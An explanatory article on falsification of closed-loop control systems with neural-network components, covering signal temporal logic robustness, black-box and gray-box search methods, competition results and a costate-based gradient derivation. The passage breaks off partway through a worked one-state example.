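# Gray-box adversarial testing of control systems with machine-learning components

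## What is being tested, and what counts as a failure?

Gray-box adversarial testing finds failures in control systems that contain a component trained on data, most often a neural network. A control system regulates a machine or physical process, called the plant, such as a car or a steam condenser. The tester simulates the plant and its controller together and searches for a starting state and an input over time that make the simulated system violate a written requirement. This search is called falsification, and a starting state and input that violate the requirement are called a counterexample. "Gray-box" means that the tester knows more than the system's inputs and outputs but less than its full equations and network weights.

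Falsification predates its use on neural networks, and the yearly ARCH-COMP competition has compared falsification tools since 2017. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) applies falsification to control loops that contain neural networks, including networks with memory, and guides the search with linear approximations of the system's behavior.

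### The loop and its limits

In a closed loop, the controller acts on the plant, and the plant's response becomes the controller's next input. In adaptive cruise control, for example, sensors measure the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, the controller computes a command from them, and the vehicle's new speed changes the next distance measurement. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) compared two versions of eight such systems, one with a conventional controller and one with a network that had learned its control rule by trial and error in simulation. They tested three of the systems for violations and applied the same requirements to both versions. Those requirements concern quantities such as pressure and torque and don't refer to the network.

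Yaghoubi and Fainekos write the loop as a differential equation over a fixed stretch of time, from 0 to T:

ẋₚ = fₚ(xₚ, w, NN(t, xₚ(·), w(·)))

Here xₚ is the state of the plant (positions, speeds, pressures), ẋₚ is its rate of change, and w is the external input, for example a driver's pressure on the throttle. NN is the network's output, and the dots in parentheses mean that it may depend on the whole history of state and input up to time t. A feedforward network uses only current values. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one moment to the next, which becomes part of the state of the loop. The network may be the controller, but it can also stand in for physics that nobody has modeled or predict a quantity the controller needs.

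A test problem also fixes which starting states and input values the tester may use. Without such limits, failures are easy to find, since any car will hit a wall if it starts a meter away at full speed. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's current benchmarks, including two with neural-network controllers. One network holds a levitating magnet at a commanded position, and the tester may command any position between 1 and 3 over 40 seconds. The other, a recurrent network, controls a steam condenser for 35 seconds, and the tester may vary the input only within the narrow range from 3.99 to 4.01.

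### Why a test of the network alone is not enough

Developers usually test a network by itself first, feeding it labeled data and measuring how far its outputs are from the correct ones. When the network is part of a control loop, this score can make the whole system look better or worse than it is.

Some classifier errors do no harm. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes a simulated car with an automatic emergency brake approaching a stationary vehicle. The braking system detects obstacles by radar within 30 m and relies on a camera and an image classifier beyond that range. Dreossi and colleagues gave the system pictures in which the classifier failed to recognize the vehicle ahead. When the car started at 25 mph and 40 m away, the missed detection led to a collision. At the same speed and 45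 m, the classifier erred again, but the car never came closer than 7.67 m. A second classifier missed a vehicle 4.88 m away, which had no effect because the brakes do not use the camera at that range.

In steering, the opposite case was far more common. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three public networks that steer a car from camera images, using 90 simulated driving scenarios. For each scenario, they measured a network's average steering error over a sequence of images and how far the car strayed from the center of its lane when the network drove. A network passed the image test if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and the driving test if the car strayed less than about one meter. The pass/fail results of the two tests differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks.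 Adding up the paper's counts, the networks passed the image test 194 times, and in 150 of those cases the car strayed too far in the driving test.

A small steering error shifts the car slightly, the next image comes from the shifted position, and the next error adds to the first. A fixed set of test images does not capture this accumulation, because the images do not depend on the network's earlier outputs. In one scenario, the error on every image stayed below 1 degree, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 m off center.

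Part of the disagreement comes from the threshold Ul Haq and colleagues chose. They derived the 2.5 degrees from a car at 30 km/h, the slowest speed they assumed on normal roads, and at higher speeds a smaller error carries the car a meter sideways in the same time. But the 1-degree case would still pass the image test under a much stricter threshold. Of the 76 cases that failed the image test, 74 also failed in the closed loop, and the two exceptions were borderline results on short roads. Large errors on images therefore usually predict closed-loop failure, but small errors are only weak evidence that the system will pass.

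The drift also has a theoretical basis, at least for controllers trained to copy an expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for some smooth, stable systems with smooth, stable experts, learned controllers of a simple smooth kind have a larger error in operation than on the expert's own data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often real loops behave that way. It is relevant here because Yaghoubi and Fainekos trained the networks in both of their case studies to imitate conventional controllers.

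### Requirements as formulas

If the loop as a whole is the thing under test, a failure has to be a property of a whole run. Testers therefore write the requirement down in advance in a formal language, most often signal temporal logic (STL). Its building blocks are inequalities about signals, such as "speed ≤ 120". The usual "and", "or" and "not" combine them, and three operators add time:

- *Always*, G[a,b] φ: the condition φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
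- *Eventually*, F[a,b] φ: φ holds at some moment in that window.
- *Until*, φ U[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some moment in the window, and φ holds from now up to that moment.

A standard example is the requirement AT1 from the competition, which concerns a car with an automatic transmission:

G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

The speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. What happens at second 21 does not matter.

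Operators can also stand inside one another. The magnet benchmark allows the magnet to be out of position for a while after each new command, so a plain "always" would be too strict. Write e for the distance between the magnet's actual and its commanded position, and d for the permitted distance, which is 0.005 plus 3% of the commanded position (0.065 for a command of 2). The requirement is then

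G[1,37] (e > d → F[0,2] G[0,1] (e < d))

Whenever the magnet is out of tolerance, it must begin one full second within tolerance no more than 2 seconds later.

The time bounds determine how long a run must last to be judged. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2022 paper, states that the run must cover the largest sum of upper bounds among operators nested inside one another. For the magnet, that sum is 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 seconds, exactly the length of the benchmark's run.

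### From a verdict to a number

A pass-or-fail verdict gives a search no direction, because a run that barely stays below the limit and a run that stays far below it both pass. STL can also give each run a number instead of a verdict. This number, called the robustness and written ρ, is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it, and its size measures the margin. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes robustness as approximately how far one could perturb the signal before the verdict changed.

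The rules for computing it follow the structure of the formula. Each inequality is first rewritten as h ≥ 0 for some quantity h, so "speed ≤ 120" becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0.

| Formula, judged at time t | Robustness |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | the value of h at time t |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
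| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each moment t′ in the window, take the smaller of two numbers: the value of ψ at t′, and the lowest value of φ between t and t′. The robustness is the largest result over all t′ |

"And" and "always" take the minimum because one violation breaks them, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success satisfies them. For the steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, the score is the smallest distance to either limit over those five seconds. No run can score above 0.25, because even a pressure held at the middle of the band is only 0.25 from each limit.

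*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through AT1 with two runs. The model simulates a car for 50 seconds from a standing start. It contains no neural network, but the same rules apply to models that do. The robustness of AT1 is 120 minus the car's top speed in the first 20 seconds. In the first run, the driver holds full throttle for about 17 seconds and then eases off. The speed reaches 119.6 within the 20-second window, so the robustness is about +0.4. The car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, but the run still counts as a pass because the window has closed. In the second run, the driver keeps the throttle fully open and the speed reaches 120.2 within the window. The robustness is about −0.2, so that input is a counterexample.

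A robustness of exactly zero does not show whether a run satisfies or violates the requirement. The competition report defines AT1 with "less than 120", while Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use "at most 120", and the robustness is identical for both. A run that peaked at exactly 120 would have zero robustness under either version, but would violate the first and satisfy the second.

### The moment that decides the value

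In both runs the top speed within the window occurs at t = 20, so the speed at that moment, called the critical time, determines the robustness. Yaghoubi and Fainekos describe the size of the robustness geometrically, as the distance between the state at the critical time and a nearby point of a critical set. When AT1 is satisfied, the critical set contains the states with a speed above 120. A search can therefore try to lower the robustness by changing the state at the critical time.

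With nested operators there are two candidates for that moment, and only the inner one is right. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with the formula

G[0,10] F[1,3] (x ≥ 0)

which demands that at every moment of the first 10 seconds, x be non-negative at some point between 1 and 3 seconds later. In their example the outer operator attains its minimum at t = 2. From there the inner operator looks at x between seconds 3 and 5 and takes the largest value, which is 0.6, at second 3. The robustness of the run is therefore 0.6.

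If the tester pushed x down at second 2, the outer time, the robustness would not change, because the window in question starts at second 3. Some earlier windows contain second 2, but they also contain second 3, so their maxima cannot fall below 0.6. Pushing x down slightly at second 3 lowers the robustness in the example from 0.6 to 0.54. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues therefore define the critical time recursively. For "always", it is the critical time of the inner formula judged from the moment when that formula has its smallest value. For "eventually", it is judged from the moment when the inner formula has its largest value. The recursion continues until only an inequality is left. For "and", the critical time is that of the side with the smaller robustness. "Not" changes the sign of the robustness but does not change the critical time.

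### Falsification as a minimization problem

Because robustness is a number rather than a pass/fail verdict, falsification becomes an optimization problem in which the search tries to minimize the robustness of a run over all permitted starting states and inputs. The search can stop at the first value below zero, because any such run is a counterexample. Proving that no counterexample exists is a different task, which requires accounting for every state the control loop can reach.

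An input signal has a value at every instant, which is far too many values for most optimizers to search over, so testers usually choose values at a few control points and interpolate between them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use 7 evenly spaced points for the throttle, each with a value between 0 and 100, and 3 for the brake, each with a value between 0 and 325. Since the car always starts at rest, these ten numbers describe a test completely, and the search runs over a ten-dimensional box. The near miss above is the vector (100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Its fourth throttle point is at 25 seconds, so the interpolated throttle is already falling during the last few seconds before the deadline, which is enough to keep the speed under 120. Setting all seven throttle values to 100 gives the counterexample.

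The competition has two sets of rules for this step. The first lets participants choose their own parameterization as long as the signal is piecewise continuous. The second prescribes the format, such as three constant segments for the magnet's commanded position and 20 for the condenser's input. A search over three constant segments can never produce a brief pulse, even if one would cause a failure. Yaghoubi and Fainekos avoid this restriction by adjusting the input as a function of time, without first reducing it to a fixed list of numbers. The F-16 benchmark, in which the aircraft must avoid hitting the ground, needs no input signal, and the tester chooses only the initial roll, pitch and yaw.

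Ten dimensions are easy to search for some requirements. Khandait and colleagues report that uniform random sampling broke a limit on the same car's engine speed in all ten of its trials, after 7.6 simulations on average. On AT1, however, it found no violation in any of ten trials, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. This is consistent with the near miss, in which the car stays just inside the limit even with three throttle points at their maximum and the brake at zero. A random draw seldom comes close to such a combination.

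A more sophisticated search has to handle a robustness function that is neither smooth nor convex. It is not smooth because every minimum and maximum in the rules can switch from one term to another. For example, if a run has two speed peaks of nearly equal height, at seconds 8 and 19, a slight change of the throttle can make the later peak the higher one. The critical time then jumps by 11 seconds, and the slope of the robustness changes abruptly. The function is not convex, or shaped like a single bowl, because of the dynamics of the plant. A little more throttle can shift the moment of a gear change and so alter the rest of the run. A search that only moves downhill can therefore stop at a local minimum where the robustness is still positive, even though there is a counterexample elsewhere in the box.

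Requirements that mix different quantities also have what Khandait and colleagues call the scale problem. Another requirement on the same car, AT6a, states that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the vehicle speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the top vehicle speed in those first 4 seconds. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,500 in two runs, and the top vehicle speed in the first 4 seconds is 34 in one run and 20 in the other. Both runs score 500, although the first came within 1 of the speed limit and the second only within 15.

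## How much can the tester see, and what does that change?

A tester who sees only the score of 500 cannot tell those two runs apart. The recorded speed signals would show the difference, and the car's equations would also show which throttle change raises the speed fastest. How the tester can search depends on how much of this information is available, and engineers usually distinguish three levels of access.

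| Access | What the tester sees | What the search can do | Main cost | Who plausibly has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs of a model that runs | Simulate, score the run, choose the next input from past scores | Many simulations | Developer; auditor with a runnable copy; attacker with a copy or a good imitation |
| Gray-box | Part of the internals, such as linear approximations along a run or the plant's equations | Compute a promising change of input, or work backward from unsafe states | Extra computation, and a source for the partial knowledge | Developer; auditor with the developer's help; attacker who knows the physics and can query the controller |
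| White-box | All equations and all network weights | Compute exact derivatives, attempt proofs | Heavy computation, with limits on the size and type of system | Developer; auditor under a disclosure agreement; attacker after a leak |

The last column is a guess based on how companies build and sell control systems, and a contract or regulation could change it. An attacker who only buys the car has less than black-box access in this sense, because without a simulator every test requires driving the real car.

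Even black-box testing assumes that the tester can run the model repeatedly. Khandait and colleagues note that some industrial models take hours for a single simulation. At one hour each, the competition's 1,500 simulations per trial would take two months.

### Searching with inputs and outputs alone

Four black-box methods are common in falsification, and all of them search over a list of numbers, such as the ten throttle and brake values for the car.

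*Uniform random sampling* draws each number independently from its permitted range, simulates the run, and repeats until a run violates the requirement. It doesn't use the robustness scores from earlier runs, so an optimizer that does no better than this baseline has gained nothing from using them.

*Simulated annealing* starts from one random list and proposes a small random change. If the change lowers the robustness, the search keeps it. If the change raises the robustness by Δ, the search keeps it with probability exp(−Δ/τ), where τ is a "temperature" that falls over time. For an increase of 0.5, this probability is 0.61 at τ = 1 and 0.007 at τ = 0.1. The search can therefore climb out of a local minimum early on and settle into one later.

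*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, simulates them and ranks them by robustness. It then moves the center of the distribution toward the best candidates and stretches the distribution in the directions that produced them. On the speed requirement AT1, the best candidates tend to have several high throttle values at once, so the distribution stretches in the direction in which those values rise together.

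*Bayesian optimization* does more computation between simulations so that it needs fewer of them. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to all the runs so far, which predicts the robustness of every untested input and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. A formula called an acquisition function then rates the untested inputs, giving high ratings to those with low predicted robustness or large uncertainty. The search simulates the highest-rated input, adds the result to its data and fits the model again. With standard methods, the time for each fit grows with the cube of the number of runs.

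The AT1 results allow a rough comparison of the four methods. Under the prescribed input format, random sampling and ATheNA, which uses simulated annealing, each failed in all ten trials. ForeSee, which uses CMA-ES, succeeded in eight trials, after an average of 473 simulations. ConBO-LS, a Bayesian optimizer, succeeded in five, after an average of 1,132.

These figures compare tools more than optimizers. ConBO-LS split one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the car's requirements, and ATheNA minimizes a combination of the robustness and a score that its users write by hand. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner. Black-box search can also succeed on AT1. Part-X, which divides the search space into regions and fits Gaussian processes locally, found a violation of the requirement in all ten trials, with about 30 simulations each.

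### Where black-box search stalls

Narrow failure regions are the simplest obstacle. If failing inputs fill a fraction p of the search box, random sampling needs 1/p draws on average to find one. For the engine-speed limit AT2, Part-X estimated p at 9% to 18%, which implies an average of roughly 6 to 11 draws. Random sampling needed 7.6 on average, which fits that range. For AT1, Part-X's upper estimate was 0.07%. Random sampling found no failure in 15,000 draws, which suggests an even smaller region, since the probability of that result would be below 5% if the region filled more than 0.02% of the box.

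An optimizer can find a narrow region of counterexamples if robustness decreases toward it, but robustness may decrease in another direction. Yaghoubi and Fainekos ran random sampling and simulated annealing 50 times each on the steam condenser, with about 600 simulations per run. Neither found a counterexample. The lowest robustness per run averaged 0.084 for random sampling and 0.050 for simulated annealing, which got closer to zero but still got stuck above it.

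Each additional input value makes a failure harder to find. Suppose a failure occurs only if each of several values lies in the top tenth of its range. Random draws then find it about once in a thousand tries with three such values, and once in ten million with seven. In the competition's benchmark with five cars in a line, the tester controls the lead car through 20 throttle and 20 brake values, so the search has 40 dimensions.

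Typical benchmarks are easier than their dimension suggests. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) reports that simple, coarse signals usually either break the requirement immediately or need only small modifications to do so. Its algorithm therefore tries coarse signals almost exhaustively before refining them. This is sensible for a first round of testing, but it may help less with a product whose developers have already tried full throttle and full braking, because the remaining failures are then more likely to need a complex signal.

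Robustness can also be flat. The AT5 requirements on the car state that after a shift into a given gear, the car must stay in that gear for 2.5 seconds. Because the gear is a whole number from 1 to 4, most small changes to the throttle don't change the sequence of gears. The robustness then stays exactly the same, so an optimizer has no direction to follow. The ATheNA team evidently had little confidence in the robustness here. For two of the four gears, they gave it a weight of zero and relied entirely on their hand-written score, which for first gear steers the first three throttle values toward 35%, 0% and 50%.

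For first gear, the form of the input signal mattered more than the choice of optimizer. When participants could choose the form, random sampling succeeded in one trial out of ten and ConBO-LS in none. When the signal had to consist of constant segments with sudden jumps, both succeeded in all ten trials, random sampling after about 20 simulations and ConBO-LS after about 10. This is probably because a sudden jump in the throttle causes quick gear changes, while a smoothly interpolated signal, which ConBO-LS used when the form was open, rarely does.

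### Signals that mask one another

The scale problem also affects requirements joined by "and". Suppose a car must satisfy both AT1, which limits its speed to 120, and AT2, which keeps the engine speed below 4,750 for 10 seconds. In one run, the vehicle speed peaks at 100 and the engine speed at 4,700. The margins are 20 and 50, and the robustness is the smaller one, 20. If the engine speed peaks at 4,100 instead, its margin grows to 650, but the robustness is still 20. A search guided by this score tries to raise the vehicle speed, even though that limit is harder to break and the engine speed was only 50 short of a violation in the first run.

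Rescaling the signals to a common range doesn't reliably solve this, because nobody knows beforehand which signal should guide the search. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) instead presents a method that learns this during the search. It treats each part of the requirement as a slot machine with unknown payouts, and divides its simulations between the part that has worked best so far and the parts it has barely tried. In the paper's experiments, it performed better than Breach, an established falsification tool, even on benchmarks with little difference in scale. However, it handles only requirements with a single "and" or "or" inside an "always".

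ForeSee extends the idea to nested requirements. At every "and" or "or", it computes a number for one selected part and records only whether the other parts hold. If it selects the engine speed in the example, the two runs score 50 and 650, and the optimizer can follow the difference. If the vehicle speed breaks its own limit, the run counts as a violation regardless of the engine speed. ForeSee therefore never compares numbers in different units, and a negative score still means that the run violates the requirement.

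ForeSee uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from computer Go, to find out which parts to select. The tree branches where the formula branches, and each path from the root to a leaf fixes one selection at every "and" and "or". ForeSee follows a path, runs CMA-ES for ten generations to lower the resulting score, and gives the path a larger reward the further the score falls. In later rounds it follows paths with high rewards more often, but it also returns to paths it has seldom tried.

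The method helps less with a plain "or". It uses the selected part's number only if the other part is already violated, and otherwise the score is plus infinity. In the two AT6a runs that both scored 500, both parts of the "or" hold because the engine speed exceeds 3,000 and the vehicle speed stays below 35. Under ForeSee's rule, both runs therefore score plus infinity whichever part it selects, so they still can't be told apart by score.

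The competition results are consistent with a modest benefit. On AT6a and two variants with other speed limits, AT6b and AT6c, ForeSee and random sampling both found a counterexample in every trial, with these average numbers of simulations:

| Requirement | ForeSee | Random sampling, prescribed format | Random sampling, free format |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT6a | 108 | 157 | 74 |
| AT6b | 252 | 472 | 251 |
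| AT6c | 149 | 327 | 185 |

ForeSee used constant segments throughout, so the prescribed format gives the fairer comparison. In that format, ForeSee needed about a third to a half fewer simulations than random sampling, but it needed hardly any fewer overall than random sampling with a free choice of signal.

### What the full equations add

A white-box tester can differentiate the loop's equations to calculate, without running the loop, how much a later state changes per unit change in the starting state or an earlier input. This derivative is called a sensitivity. Suppose a toy loop's next state is 0.9 times the current state plus 0.1 times the input. Raising the input by 1 for a single step raises the next state by 0.1, and the state nine steps after that by 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039.

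A black-box tester can estimate a sensitivity by simulating twice with slightly different inputs, but has to repeat this for every input value. The steam condenser's run lasts 35 seconds, in steps of 0.01 seconds. If the input can change at every step, a full set of estimates takes about 3,500 extra simulations, more than twice the number allowed in a whole trial. Yaghoubi and Fainekos built on earlier white-box work that instead computed sensitivities from the equations and used them to adjust the starting state and the segments of the input.

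Full access also makes proofs possible, since proving a claim about all runs requires a description that covers them, but it doesn't make proofs easy. Yang and Ozay (2021) point out in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* that a simple plant can become hard to analyze once a complicated controller closes the loop. They add that most verification problems with continuous states are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case.

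### Two meanings of "gray-box"

In Yaghoubi and Fainekos's work, a gray-box tester has linearizations of the loop but neither its equations nor the network's architecture. A linearization describes how the system responds to small changes near one point of a run. Its matrix A gives the effect of each state on the rate of change of every state, and its matrix B gives the effect of each input on those rates. The steam condenser has five plant states and its recurrent controller has six more, so A is an 11-by-11 matrix. The tester can use a series of these matrices along a run to compute how to change the whole input signal so that the robustness falls.

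Both case studies are models in Simulink, a program in which engineers assemble a system from graphical blocks. Simulink's linearization command differentiates each block in the model and combines the results. To do this, the command reads the entire model, including every layer of the network, even though the tester has only gray-box access.

A developer could keep the weights private by running the command and giving an outside auditor only the matrices. But the auditor would then depend on the developer for new matrices after every change of input, and would have to trust that they are correct or spot-check them against simulations with slightly altered inputs.

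Simulink can also estimate the matrices numerically, by perturbing the model and measuring its response. Yaghoubi and Fainekos note that numerical estimates would extend their method to black-box systems, though they strongly recommend the block-by-block calculation as faster and more accurate. The numerical variant is not strictly black-box, because the tester must be able to set the controller's internal states in the simulator. For the condenser, perturbing each state and input separately takes 12 perturbations at every sampled moment.

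Yang and Ozay acknowledge that they use the same word for a different situation. Their tester knows the equations of the plant but nothing about the controller's internals. The tester can only query the controller by giving it a sensor reading and observing the command it returns. A car maker that knows its own vehicle well and buys a sealed controller from a supplier would be in this position.

### Working backward from the unsafe states

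In Yang and Ozay's setting, the tester chooses a starting state and two kinds of disturbance. One acts on the plant, like a gust of wind, and the other is noise in the sensor readings. Both have fixed limits. Time advances in steps, and at each step the controller turns the latest reading into a command. The tester wants to drive the plant into a set of unsafe states, and the algorithm starts from that end:

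1. From the plant's equations, compute states from which the physical disturbance can force a violation whatever the controller does. These states are the first target.
2. Find a sensor reading that is dangerous under every possible command. This means that for each command, at least one true state compatible with the reading can move into the target in one step, given a suitable disturbance.
3. Query the controller for its actual command at that reading.
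4. Compute the states compatible with the reading from which this command and a suitable disturbance lead into the target. They become the new target.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the target contains a permitted starting state. Then simulate forward from there, choosing the noise and the disturbance at each step so that the plant moves from one target to the next.

The set calculations in steps 1, 2 and 4 use only the plant's equations and the controller's output when queried, so they are no harder for a large network than for a simple rule. If no reading is dangerous under every command, the algorithm divides the range of commands into smaller pieces, looks for a reading that is dangerous under every command in one piece, and queries the controller to check that its command for that reading falls within that piece.

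Any scenario found this way is a counterexample for the model, because the targets contain only states from which a violation is possible. But the algorithm can miss counterexamples, because it follows one reading at a time and a poor choice can lead to a dead end.

The controller must also be memoryless, meaning its command depends only on the latest reading. The algorithm works backward, so when it queries the controller it has not yet fixed the earlier part of the run, and a controller with memory might answer the same reading differently depending on that history. Yang and Ozay give a toy system of six states in which two states require opposite commands but can produce the same reading. A memoryless controller gives the same command in both and so fails in one, while a controller that stores where the run began can sometimes distinguish them. The restriction excludes the steam condenser's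 recurrent network, which the linearization method can handle.

Yang and Ozay tried the algorithm on a point that drifts steadily toward an obstacle and must pass it on the left or right. It found a violation for each of four controllers, one of them a feedforward neural network, in 21 to 24 seconds. S-TaLiRo, a widely used black-box falsification tool, found a violation for only one of the four and ran for 51 to 96 minutes on the other three without success. The violations typically arise near the line where the controller switches between passing on the left and passing on the right. Sensor noise puts the reading on the wrong side of the line, the controller steers back toward the line, and this repeats until it is too late to avoid the obstacle.

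In another example, two self-driving cars approach an intersection, and each runs the same program, which gives priority to the car that can cross sooner. Dozens of simulations with random noise ended without a collision. The algorithm found a run in which the cars are equally far from the intersection and moving at the same speed, but noise makes each car estimate that it is ahead, so both accelerate and they collide.

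Yang and Ozay also generated 18 random obstacle problems with 2, 6 or 10 state variables. In 11 of them, the algorithm found a violation from a permitted starting state. In the other seven, the violating run began outside the permitted region. They simulated each problem ten times from the starting state the algorithm found, using random noise. The 110 simulations of the 11 successes produced only four violations, so the choice of noise and disturbance mattered a great deal. However, all 18 problems used controllers that plan ahead by optimization, and the evidence on neural networks comes from only two examples, the obstacle problem and a camera-based steering network.

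The comparison with S-TaLiRo is uneven, as Yang and Ozay acknowledge, because S-TaLiRo doesn't use a plant model, which makes the problem harder. In the intersection example, S-TaLiRo also completed only 50 iterations because each simulation with that controller was slow.

The method's main limitation is that it requires a simple plant. Yang and Ozay's implementation handles plants with linear dynamics that may switch between several modes, and they tested it with up to ten state variables. It can treat a mild nonlinearity, such as air drag on a car, as a bounded uncertainty. The competition's F-16 model, with 16 continuous variables and strongly nonlinear flight dynamics, is far more complex than anything they tried.

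## How is a gradient computed through the whole loop?

A simulated run shows how close the loop came to violating its requirement, but the tester also needs to know which change to the starting state or input would bring it closer. Yaghoubi and Fainekos compute this for every moment of the run with one forward simulation and one calculation backward in time. The backward calculation starts at the critical time and tracks a vector called the costate, which gives how a small change in the state at each moment would affect the final cost. The backward calculation has to include the network as well as the plant, because any change in the state also changes the network's output.

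### A cost with a usable slope

Because robustness is not smooth, Yaghoubi and Fainekos replace it with a smoother cost, which they rebuild after every step of the search. Computing the robustness of a run also yields the critical time, t∗, and the nearest violating point, z∗, which is the point of the critical set closest to the state at t∗. They hold both fixed and minimize half the squared distance between them and the next run:

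J = ½ |xₚ(t∗) − z∗|²

In the near miss on AT1, the car reached 119.6 at second 20. Since z∗ is a speed of 120, J is ½ · (120 − 119.6)² = 0.08. The factor ½ only cancels the 2 from differentiating the square.

Lowering J is useful only if it also lowers the robustness. *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) proves that it does for requirements of the form "always stay out of this unsafe set". For these requirements, a run's robustness is its smallest distance to the set over all times. If a new run is closer to z∗ at t∗ than the old run was, its distance to the set at t∗ is below the old run's robustness. The new run's robustness cannot exceed that distance, so it is also lower than the old run's, even if the new run comes closest to the set at another time.

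This argument fails for "eventually", where the robustness is the largest value in a window. For example, in a run tested against F[0,1] (x ≥ 0), x might peak first at 0.30 and later at 0.29. If an input change cuts the first peak to 0.20 but lifts the second to 0.35, J falls and the robustness rises. Small steps avoid the problem when one peak is clearly higher than the other. The algorithm also uses one simulation after every step to compute the true robustness, so it can reject a bad step.

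### The costate equation

Write x for the plant state together with the network's internal state, if it has one. The loop is then

dx/dt = f(x, w)

The requirement concerns only the plant, so the network can be in any state at t∗. Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore build a target r∗ from z∗ and the network's state at t∗ in the current run, which makes the network's entries in x(t∗) − r∗ zero.

A change of input at second 2 shifts every later state, and the tester does not know these shifts without simulating again. Optimal control, the theory of choosing inputs that minimize a cost, has a standard way to get rid of them. It adds the loop's equation to the cost, multiplied by a function of time λ(t) that the tester is free to choose. All integrals here run from 0 to t∗:

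J̄ = ½ |x(t∗) − r∗|² + ∫ λᵀ (f(x, w) − dx/dt) dt

The expression in parentheses is zero on any real run, so J̄ equals J whatever λ is. Next, define the Hamiltonian H = λᵀ f(x, w) and integrate the term with dx/dt by parts:

J̄ = ½ |x(t∗) − r∗|² + λ(0)ᵀ x(0) − λ(t∗)ᵀ x(t∗) + ∫ (H + (dλ/dt)ᵀ x) dt

Now change the starting state by a small δx(0) and the input by a small δw(t). The states shift by some unknown δx(t), and to first order the cost changes by

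δJ̄ = (x(t∗) − r∗ − λ(t∗))ᵀ δx(t∗) + λ(0)ᵀ δx(0) + ∫ [(∂H/∂x + dλ/dt)ᵀ δx + (∂H/∂w)ᵀ δw] dt

The unknown shifts appear twice, once at t∗ and once inside the integral. Two conditions on λ make both of their coefficients zero:

λ(t∗) = x(t∗) − r∗

dλ/dt = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ λ

The first condition fixes the costate λ at the critical time t∗, and the second determines it at all earlier times. Its entries for the network are zero at t∗ but generally nonzero earlier, because the network's memory affects later commands and, through them, the plant.

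With this choice only the changes under the tester's control are left:

δJ̄ = λ(0)ᵀ δx(0) + ∫ λᵀ (∂f/∂w) δw dt

To make δJ̄ negative, the tester takes each change opposite to its coefficient:

δx(0) = −λ(0)

δw(t) = −(∂f/∂w)ᵀ λ(t)

Each term is then the negative of a square, so a small enough step in this direction lowers the cost unless the gradient is zero. The algorithm applies only the plant entries of δx(0) because the network's memory normally starts at zero.

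The backward calculation takes little compute, even though δw(t) is a whole signal. It tracks one number per state variable of the loop (11 for the steam condenser), regardless of how finely the input varies.

### Matrices in place of equations

The equations of the loop enter this calculation only through ∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂w, evaluated along the run. These are the matrices A and B of the linearization, which Simulink can supply. For a feedforward network that issues a command u, the chain rule gives

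A = ∂fₚ/∂xₚ + (∂fₚ/∂u) (∂NN/∂xₚ)

The first term is the plant's own response, and the second is the response through the network. A gray-box tester receives only their sum, which is sufficient for the costate equation.

Simulink computes the matrices at separate moments, and the costate equation needs them at all times. Yaghoubi and Fainekos interpolate. Between two sampled moments tₖ and tₖ₊₁ they use

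A(t) = (1 − s) Aₖ + s Aₖ₊₁, with s = (t − tₖ) / (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)

and the same formula for B(t). If an entry of A is −1 at 0.4 seconds and −2 at 0.6 seconds, its value at 0.45 seconds is −1.25. The working equations are then

dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀ λ and δw(t) = −B(t)ᵀ λ(t)

The interpolation is approximate and becomes inaccurate where the matrices change quickly between samples. Yaghoubi and Fainekos let the tester choose the number of samples. The rest is standard theory. To first order, small deviations from a run follow the linearization along that run. *Control Disturbance Rejection in Neural ODEs* (2025) uses the same fact to find the worst disturbance for a neural network written as a differential equation.

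### An example with one state

A made-up loop with one state can be calculated by hand. The plant is dx/dt = x + u + w, and the linearized network outputs u = −2x. So A = 1 + 1 · (−2) = −1 and B = 1, and the closed loop is dx/dt = −x + w. The loop starts at x(0) = 0, the tester may choose w between −1 and 1, and the requirement is G[0,1] (x ≤ 0.5).

The starting input is the constant w = 0.5. The state rises as x(t) = 0.5 (1 − exp(−t)) and reaches its highest value, 0.316, at t = 1, so t∗ = 1, z∗ = 0.5 and the robustness is 0.184.

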